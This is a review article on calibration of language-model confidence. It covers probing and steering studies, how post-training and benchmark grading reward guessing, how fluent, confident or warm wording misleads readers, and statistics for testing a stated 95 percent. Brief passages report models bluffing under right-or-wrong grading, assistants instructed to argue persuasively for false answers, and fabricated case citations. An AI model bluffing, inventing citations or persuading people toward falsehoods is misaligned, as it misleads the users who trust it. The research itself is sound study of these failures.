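In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that a model may have information about whether its answer is right but not use it when writing its confidence number. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

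Researchers fitted *probes*, which are weighted sums of a model's activations that predict some quantity. One probe predicted how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts. In Qwen, its output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the number the model would write when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between these two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

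In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly always close to right angles. The near-right angle between the two probes therefore means that they have about as much in common as two random directions would. Miao and Ungar checked this with sets of ten directions for each quantity and found roughly the separation of random sets. The result is still surprising, because the two quantities ought to be closely related.

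Steering shows that a model's stated confidence depends only loosely on the question. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama's stated confidence averaged 45 percent, and adding or subtracting a multiple of the confidence direction moved that average anywhere from 18 to 86 percent. Miao and Ungar used this to build a correction. For each question, the accuracy probe predicts a success rate, and the method steers the model until it states a confidence close to that rate. On held-out mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The correction needs outside data, because the accuracy probe has to be fitted on questions with known outcomes.

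They also report that when the model is asked for a solution and a rating together, the two directions become partly opposite, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But in their prompt the rating comes before the solution, so the model has not yet reasoned through the problem when it writes the number. The cause may instead be the instruction to solve the problem.

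### Confidence as readiness to commit

A confidence number might reflect whether the model is disposed to stand by its answer, as well as whether the answer is correct. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had earlier linked confidence to that kind of behavior in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with the option of declining to answer. Token probability and written confidence each helped to predict when a model would decline, and steering Gemma 3 27B towards lower confidence made it decline more often.

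*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how well a model's confidence rating predicts whether its answer is right and whether the model commits to that answer. In the first stage, the model answers a question and rates its confidence, with no hint of a second stage. In the second stage, it sees its answer again and chooses whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The rating gets a separate AUROC score for each prediction, based on the same questions.

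The test covered eight model setups. Four answered without step-by-step reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B), and four reasoned first (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B again). Written confidence predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The average gap for token probability was indistinguishable from zero after a temperature adjustment.

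Ratings can predict a model's choices better than they predict correctness even when they are genuine estimates of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60 percent, for example, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if they predicted correctness only moderately well. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probability could explain and tested the remainder. In the four setups without reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but had no consistent relation to correctness (0.49).

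Kumaran reads that remainder as a separate "readiness to commit", but it could also be an error in the model's internal estimate that affects both the rating and the later choice. The experiment doesn't clearly separate these readings. Under either one, part of the number concerns the model's behavior and gives a listener no information about the answer. The method also assumes that token probability captures most of the model's information about correctness. This is plausible for models that answer at once but doubtful for reasoning models, because written confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

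Gemma 4's activations showed the same imbalance. A probe applied right after the answer, before the second-stage prompt, predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

The written number still gives some information about whether an answer is correct. Across the 46 combinations, its AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, and models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every case tested with the standard prompt.

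The experiments all suggest that models contain some information about their own correctness, and that the written number is not a direct report of it. Beyond that, they agree less. The stored-signal and commitment experiments point to the same position just after the answer, but they share a lead author and rely heavily on Gemma models. Miao and Ungar asked for ratings before the model had answered, so their written numbers can't have come from a signal stored after the answer. The experiments that edited activations covered only open-weight models with up to 31 billion parameters. For larger models and closed ones such as GPT-4o, the evidence is only behavioral.

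### How next-word training ties answers to success rates

A *base model* is a model trained only to predict the next word. At each token of the training text, it receives a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so it is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

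To see how this could calibrate whole answers, suppose a base model puts 70 percent of its probability on its favorite answer to each question in some group, but the favorite is right only 60 percent of the time. Treating all other answers as one alternative, its average penalty is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the 70 percent to 60 would reduce the penalty to about 0.673. Training adjusts the model wherever a small change reduces the penalty, so it should remove an error like this one even if nobody asks for calibration and the model never writes a confidence number.

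Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's answer frequencies are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce the penalty. The rest of their account is a conjecture with partial proofs. To shift probability towards "Paris" in all its wordings, a model has to start at the first token, before it has written any of them. It therefore needs a way to compute, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer. That seems easy for a capital city but is hard for a long calculation, because the model can't predict its answer until it has done the calculation.

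The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it after reasoning or other kinds of training. More than 650 tests, on models from 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, support this. On trivia, factual and mathematics questions, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. When base models reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its margin was small because many attempts went wrong in different ways.

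These results concern agreement among repeated answers, so they do not show whether the same base model would write a sensible percentage. The base models that Miao and Ungar tested often did not write one.

A calibrated base model can still make things up. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20 percent wrong. A well-calibrated model spreads its guesses over many dates, so each has a low probability, but a user who sees one reply sees only the date and not its probability.

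### What post-training changes

Early evidence suggested that post-training damages this calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted the model's probabilities for the answer letters A to D against its accuracy on part of the MMLU exam. The points lay close to the line of perfect calibration before post-training but not after it.

Rewarding a model for right answers can be enough to make its answers more consistent than they are accurate. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and that these frequencies are calibrated. If the model keeps answering in those proportions, it is right with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If it always gives the more common answer, it is right with probability 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving the more common answer. The share of its responses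 that give that answer rises towards 100 percent, but the answer is still right only 60 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can distort a model's token probabilities without destroying the information in them. When Kadavath and colleagues tested models trained this way, the probabilities looked miscalibrated, but adjusting the temperature largely fixed them on several tests. For example, if training has sharpened the probabilities as much as halving the temperature would, doubling the temperature restores them.

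According to Cacioli's summary, Katherine Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though it is still too high when the prompt simply asks for a number.

More recently, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. Further training to favor the preferred of two responses made calibration much worse. This fits their theory, because preference training, unlike training on examples, doesn't use the next-word penalty.

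Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways. The first version imitated a stronger model's correct solutions. The second learned by reinforcement from whether its final answers were right. The third used *on-policy distillation*, in which it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities at each step. They then measured how concentrated each version's token probabilities were before, during and after its reasoning. They call their results calibration, but they mostly measured discrimination.

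Before any reasoning, the AUROC of the model's confidence for predicting which problems it would solve was 0.59 for the starting model, 0.64 after distillation and 0.53 after imitation. After reinforcement learning it was 0.32, well below the chance level of 0.5, so the model tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Li and colleagues also took a majority vote among the tenth of each model's solutions with the highest confidence after reasoning. This raised accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 percent for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it by about five points for the other two. Post-training therefore doesn't always make confidence less informative. In this experiment, reinforcement learning did so before reasoning but improved the signal after it.

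### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a broader explanation of why models so rarely admit doubt. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and admitting doubt scores zero, so guessing is better for any $p$ above zero.

They propose telling the model a threshold $t$ in advance and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

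$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75 percent the deduction is 3 points. (The paper says 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance the best guess is right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, 3 points off for an error | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −2.80 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | 0 |
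| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. The researchers conclude that developers who compete on these scores will end up with models that bluff.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim about developers is harder to verify because companies rarely disclose what they optimize. Still, there is good evidence that models respond to such incentives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that gave a point for a correct answer or an open admission of uncertainty, and nothing for an error. The model had rarely declined questions before, but after training it declined 55 percent of them in a factual test and 28 percent in a hard science test. Its accuracy on the questions it answered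 rose from 22 to 40 percent in the factual test and from 49 to 61 percent in the science test, while its overall accuracy fell slightly. Used alone, that reward would favor declining every question, so the result is stronger evidence that incentives matter than evidence of which incentive is best.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains a stated 95 percent. A right-or-wrong grader gives "1869, 95 percent sure" and "1869, 60 percent sure" the same score, so it doesn't push the confidence number up or towards the model's success rate. Unless developers also train the confidence number itself, its level depends on whatever else shaped the model.

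Training a model to state its confidence may make the number better at separating right answers from wrong ones without making it match the model's success rate. Cacioli then trained Gemma 3 4B to write high confidence when most of ten sampled answers had been right, and low confidence when most had been wrong. On 1,000 held-out trivia questions, the trained model almost always wrote either "95%" or "5%", about equally often. The AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774, making the number a useful guide to which answers to check. But the answers marked 95 percent were right 77 percent of the time, and those marked 5 percent were right 22 percent.

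## Why confident or fluent wording is weak evidence of accuracy

Many chatbot answers come without a confidence figure, so users have to judge from the wording whether to believe them. A user who asks when the Suez Canal opened may read, "The Suez Canal opened in 1859, giving ships a direct route between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea." The date is wrong, but the sentence is well written, and many readers would take such a flat statement as a sign that the writer is sure, even though it contains no confidence marker. A clumsy, hesitant answer such as "Not certain, maybe 1869?" would have been right.

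Fluency is how smoothly prose reads, and confident wording signals how sure the speaker is, but whether a claim is correct depends on the facts. Fluent or confident wording is evidence of correctness only if something in the process that produced the text links the wording to the facts. With people there is often a loose link, since someone who is guessing tends to hesitate or stay vague. The link between fluency and truth is much weaker in a language model.

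### How a false sentence comes out smooth

Suppose that after the words "The Suez Canal opened in", a model gives "1869" a probability of 60 percent and "1859" a probability of 40 percent, then picks one. The grammar, the tone and any later clause about the Mediterranean are about equally probable after either year, so the true and false sentences may differ only in the date. The reader sees the chosen year but not the token probabilities that reflected the model's uncertainty.

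Invented details can look as well formed as real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on people relying too much on AI, notes that models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. One of its examples is a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a model had made up. Case citations have a standard format, which a model can reproduce whether or not the case exists.

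A model can also express different levels of confidence in the same answer when instructed to. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked GPT-3.5 a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. It correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. The researchers instructed it to explain why it was sure of this answer, why it was somewhat sure, and why it was not sure, and it wrote all three explanations. In one "not sure" explanation, it said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

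Without such instructions, explanations tend to sound confident. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes but test neither. The people whose preferences guide post-training may favor long, detailed explanations. And once the model has written an answer, it may continue with words that make that answer look likely, whatever that answer is.

### How often answers with a given marker are right

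A marker such as "fairly certain" could still be useful if a model used it consistently. If answers containing it were right 70 percent of the time on every subject, a reader could take it to mean "70 percent", whatever people mean by it.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. Seven models, including GPT-4o and several small open-weight models, answered questions from seven datasets on subjects such as medicine, law and grade-school mathematics. The researchers defined a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are right. They measured this share on one part of a dataset, then used it to predict the marker's accuracy elsewhere.

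On held-out questions from the same dataset, the ECE averaged 0.08. On other datasets it averaged 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 for numbers that the same models stated when asked. The comparison within a dataset favors the markers, because Liu and colleagues fitted each marker's value to known outcomes but did not adjust the stated numbers. The result shows that someone with an answer key can estimate how often a model is right when it uses each marker on one kind of question, but it doesn't show that models choose words better than numbers.

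The markers transferred badly because their accuracy mostly followed the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. So if a model gets most questions right in one subject and half in another, its "fairly certain" answers will probably be right at different rates in each.

Accuracy varied more when the dataset changed than when the marker changed. Liu and colleagues measure this variation as the standard deviation of accuracy divided by its mean. For markers that appeared at least 100 times, this ratio averaged 0.12 between different markers on the same dataset and 0.24 for the same marker on different datasets. If accuracy averages 70 percent, those ratios correspond to standard deviations of about 9 and 17 percentage points.

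Even the order of the markers by accuracy changed from one dataset to another. The rank correlation between datasets, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.21, and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached only 0.37. More accurate models tended to keep a steadier order, but this trend is based on only seven models.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* at first seems more encouraging about the ranking. It covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets, and compares markers with the model's internal confidence rather than with correctness. The researchers estimated internal confidence from agreement among repeated responses, then averaged it over all sentences containing a given marker.

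These averages also transferred poorly. Depending on the model, they differed from the internal confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. But the ranking seemed to transfer well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models.

Much of that stability came from the researchers' decision to count the absence of any hedge as a marker. When they left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. So the difference between hedging and not hedging is most of what carries over from one subject to another. A listener can give some weight to the fact that a model hedged, but little to whether it wrote "probably" or "I think".

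Even whether a model hedges is only indirectly related to accuracy here, because a model can be consistent and wrong, like the one that kept answering "1859". Still, the researchers found that wrong answers generally came with lower-confidence markers than right ones. When a prompt told four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, the markers became less distinct in all four.

### What readers infer from the prose

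Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its prose alone. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions, together with a model's answer and the explanation it wrote by default, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

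The researchers took the model's own confidence from token probabilities and did not show it to the readers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the answer letter. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

In the second experiment, 179 people read responses in which the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Each reader saw a mixture, and the wording did not depend on how confident the model really was. The table compares the model's own confidence with the readers' estimates. Its last column uses only the second experiment's ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

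| Measure and model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| ECE, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers who saw the model's default explanations separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.6. Those who thought they knew the subject well did no better than the others. The model's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, so they contained information about the model's errors that its explanations didn't convey.

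Readers of the multiple-choice explanations also overestimated how often the models were right. This is partly because the researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included unusually many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini, for example, was right on 63 percent of the selected trivia questions but 85 percent of the larger set they came from. A reader who rightly expected 85 percent in ordinary use would have looked overconfident by 22 points. But the selection doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

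Readers were most confident when given long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), less confident with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

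The markers also strongly affected readers, who gave lower probabilities to "not sure" explanations than to "somewhat sure" ones, and the highest to "sure" ones. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 0.65 or less, "sure" explanations when it was above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" explanations in between. With ratings selected to match confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones for all three models.

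The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. But averaged over every pair of cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers still had an AUROC of 0.65 and an ECE of 0.20, both better than with default explanations. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

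Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help readers find better ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, readers also chose their own answers after reading the model's, and these choices were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most readers knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. Knowing which answers to check is more useful to someone who can look things up.

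### Track record and tone

People who use the same assistant repeatedly might learn how far to trust it, whatever its writing style. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They instructed the assistants to argue for assigned answers as persuasively as possible and allowed them to make false claims. Because the errors were deliberate, the results don't show how often ordinary mistakes mislead people.

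In the first experiment, 123 students each discussed five two-option reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, and the students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth, a question they had been unsure about, it argued against their original answer. It won over 95 percent of students after a perfect record, 80 percent after a mixed one and 61 percent after four errors out of four. (The researchers estimate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.)

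The second experiment repeated this with 128 other students but never showed them the right answers. The assistant persuaded 90, 88 and 89 percent of them, so its record made no visible difference.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. When students had received feedback on the earlier questions, the assistant persuaded 67 percent of them if it had been right on all of those questions and 21 percent if it had been wrong on all of them. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

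Some students in the third experiment got a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer without an argument. Hints persuaded 17 percent of students on the final question, while conversations persuaded 42 percent. Much of the persuasion therefore came from the prose, even though every answer it supported on that question was false.

Students could distinguish good arguments from bad ones somewhat. On the earlier questions, where most had firm views, the assistant in no-feedback conversations persuaded students it disagreed with 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. Correct hints given without an argument had no such advantage over incorrect ones. An argument can help a reader who knows enough to test it, but nearly half of the arguments for wrong answers still persuaded students.

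Trust in an assistant mostly started high and fell when feedback exposed errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the assistant proved itself. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people to accept its assigned answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisors. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, which may partly explain the difference, though the experiment did not test length separately.

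Tone can also sway readers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Some participants saw neutral answers, while the others saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web.

When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer (p = 0.03). It had no significant effect on accuracy. The estimated effect on agreement was nearly as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore raise agreement in general, not just agreement with errors. Both p-values are close to 0.05, so the result needs repeating.

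The same experiment gives clearer evidence about checking. Yazan and colleagues tracked which pages participants opened and found that 82 consulted ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. Whether people checked depended on personal habit, and whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect.

### What it takes to make wording informative

The experiment with matched wording is good evidence that readers can learn something about accuracy from wording. But someone has to build the connection between wording and accuracy, and it has several parts.

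The system first needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can't use the wording to tell them apart any better than the signal does, and reducing the signal to three phrases usually loses some detail. This is one likely reason readers with matched wording reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.69, while the token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78.

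The phrases then have to follow the signal by a fixed rule, and someone has to count how often the answers given with each phrase are right. Suppose a system writes "I am sure" on 120 of 200 held-out questions and gets 114 of them right, and writes "I am not sure" on the other 80 and gets 48 right. On that kind of question, "I am sure" means 95 percent and "I am not sure" means 60 percent, apart from sampling error, and a reader can use the phrases much like numbers. If the system wrote "I am sure" on all 200, the phrase would mean only the overall success rate of 81 percent. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the count would have to be repeated for another subject.

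Readers also have to interpret the phrases in roughly the same way, but in the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, they agreed only moderately. When the researchers averaged each person's ratings for every combination of wording and length, the correlation between two people's averages was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia. Since length alone raises readers' confidence, a long explanation can also partly undo the effect of an honest "I am not sure".

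### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the *Model Spec* (2025). In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reproduces the default behaviors from the first version, published in 2024, which include "Express uncertainty".

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the company's intentions for its model Claude and is used in training it. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where it matters. According to thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the constitution counts being "calibrated", among other qualities, as part of honesty.

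Training towards these aims may well improve a model's wording, but a listener can't learn from either document how often an answer is right when Claude or ChatGPT calls it "probable". That has to be measured, and the available measurements are less reassuring than the aims. OpenAI had been publishing its Model Spec for more than a year when it released GPT-5. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that the internal confidence behind GPT-5's markers was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Only one of the 13 models tested, which did not include Claude, did worse on other datasets.

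## How to test a stated 95 percent on held-out questions

Suppose a publisher wants its editors to look up dates for history books with a language model, and to accept answers unchecked when they come with a stated confidence of 95 percent. The publisher needs to know how often those answers are right. It has to run its own test, because the developer's documents probably won't help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through technical reports from nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

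### Running the test

1. Define the use. Here, editors ask for the dates of events in history books and don't check answers that come with "95 percent".
2. Draw held-out questions at random from that use, for example from manuscripts whose dates an editor has already verified. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) recommends the same for small classifiers, because the amount of training data did not settle how well calibrated they were. Choosing questions by hand can change the success rate a lot, as it did when Steyvers and colleagues included unusually many doubtful ones.
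3. Freeze the system, including the model version, prompt, settings and tools. If the publisher changes the prompt after seeing the results, it needs new questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since that changes the model's behavior.
4. Fix the rule for correctness before anyone sees an answer. The rule has to settle whether "1869 or 1870" counts as right, for instance. Someone should also check the answer key, because if 2 percent of its dates are wrong, a system that is right 95 percent of the time will appear to be right about 93 percent of the time.
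5. Collect each answer and its confidence together, in the form that editors will see, and save the full text.
6. Score the results. The main figure is the share of right answers among those with a stated confidence of 95 percent. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, covers all the answers.
7. Report the uncertainty, since another draw of questions would have given a somewhat different success rate.

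The publisher should also decide in advance which answers count as "95 percent". Stated confidences tend to be one of a few round numbers, so the publisher can often use only the answers marked exactly 95. If there are too few of these, it can use all answers in a band, such as 93 to 97 percent, and compare their success rate with their average stated confidence.

### What 20 or 200 answers can show

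Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The success rate on the sample is then an estimate of the rate in the population, and a confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. A 95 percent interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of tests. (This 95 percent has nothing to do with the model's.)

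The textbook interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $n$ is the number of answers. For 19 right answers out of 20, it runs from 85 to 105 percent, so its upper end is impossible and its lower end is too high. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such intervals miss the true rate too often when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1, as a claimed 95 percent is.

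The *Wilson interval* handles these cases much better. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives it as

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for a 95 percent interval. For 19 out of 20, the numerator is $1.046 \pm 0.135$ and the denominator is 1.192, so the interval runs from 0.764 to 0.991.

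| Right answers | Success rate | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91–97% |
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93–96% |

A result of 19 out of 20 is weak evidence that the stated 95 percent is accurate, because a system whose true success rate is 90 percent would do at least that well in 39 percent of such tests. With 180 right out of 200, the interval for the true success rate excludes 95 percent, so bad luck in the draw of questions is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

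The publisher can work out in advance how many answers it needs. Suppose it will reject the claim of 95 percent only if the success rate is so low that a system with a true rate of 95 percent would do that badly at most 5 percent of the time. (This is a one-sided 5 percent test.) It also wants an 80 percent chance of rejecting the claim if the true rate is really some lower figure $p_1$. Write $p_0$ for the claimed rate, and let $s_0 = \sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ and $s_1 = \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ be the standard deviations of a single outcome at the two rates. By the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, the publisher then needs

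$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.645\,s_0 + 0.842\,s_1}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

answers, where 1.645 comes from the 5 percent test and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance. If the true rate is 90 percent, the fraction is $(1.645 \times 0.218 + 0.842 \times 0.3)/0.05 \approx 12.2$, and its square is about 150 answers. If the true rate is 93 percent, the same calculation gives about 820, because the answers needed grow with the inverse square of the gap.

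These sample sizes rely on an approximation. NIST describes a correction that adds $1/(p_0 - p_1)$, which raises them to about 170 and 870. An exact calculation supports the correction in the first case. With 170 answers, the publisher would reject the claim at 14 or more errors. A system with a true rate of 95 percent would make at least 14 errors in 4.7 percent of such tests, and one with a true rate of 90 percent would do so in 81 percent.

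Only answers with a stated confidence of about 95 percent count towards these totals. If three in ten answers qualify, the publisher needs 500 questions to get 150 qualifying answers, and about 2,700 to get 820.

Failing to reject the claim doesn't confirm it, especially in a small test. A publisher that needs a success rate of at least 93 percent should check the lower end of the interval. With 190 right out of 200, the success rate matches the stated 95 percent exactly, but the lower end is 91 percent, which is too low to rule out a success rate below 93 percent.

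### When 200 questions are worth fewer

All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. Seidenfeld's two-headed coin was an extreme violation of that assumption, and real tests often violate it more mildly. If five of the publisher's questions come from a manuscript's chapter on the Suez Canal, a model with little information about the canal may get several of them wrong together.

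*GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard adjustment from survey sampling, called the *design effect*:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Here $m$ is the average number of questions per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives an effective sample size. Suppose the 200 questions come from 40 chapters, five from each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 200 answers carry about as much information as 67 independent ones. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the Wilson interval to samples like this by using an effective sample size. If 90 percent of the answers are correct, the interval widens from 85–93 percent to about 80–95 percent and no longer excludes the stated 95 percent.

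The effect can be large in published benchmarks. Miller computed *clustered standard errors* for Anthropic models' scores. These account for how often answers in the same group are right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, against 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent. Since a standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the DROP questions provided only about as much evidence as a ninth as many independent questions would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

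Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* mentions a usual minimum of about 50, so forty chapters would be a little too few. The simplest remedy is to draw one question per chapter, which avoids most of the problem. Otherwise, the publisher should report the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

Asking the same 20 questions ten times each also produces 200 answers, but they are still answers to only 20 questions. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and then computing the standard error across questions. Repetition removes some of the noise from the model's random choice of words. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one six times instead of once reduces the variance by five ninths. Even unlimited repetition would reduce it by only two thirds, because the remaining third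 comes from which questions are in the sample.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

Testers often drop replies that contain no answer or no confidence number that a program can read, then compute the success rate from the rest. This can make a system look much better than it is if the dropped replies are mostly to hard questions.

Suppose the publisher asks 200 questions, drops 20 replies as unreadable, and finds that 171 of the other 180 answers are right, a success rate of 95 percent. If all 20 missing answers were also claimed at 95 percent and were wrong, the true rate would be 171 out of 200, or 85.5 percent. If all 20 were right, it would be 95.5 percent. Reporting this range is better than assuming that the missing replies resemble the others.

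A refusal such as "I don't know" doesn't state 95 percent confidence in any answer, so the publisher should leave it out of the success rate at 95 percent. The publisher should still report the number of refusals, because a system that answers only the easiest third of the questions may be well calibrated on them but not much use to the editors.

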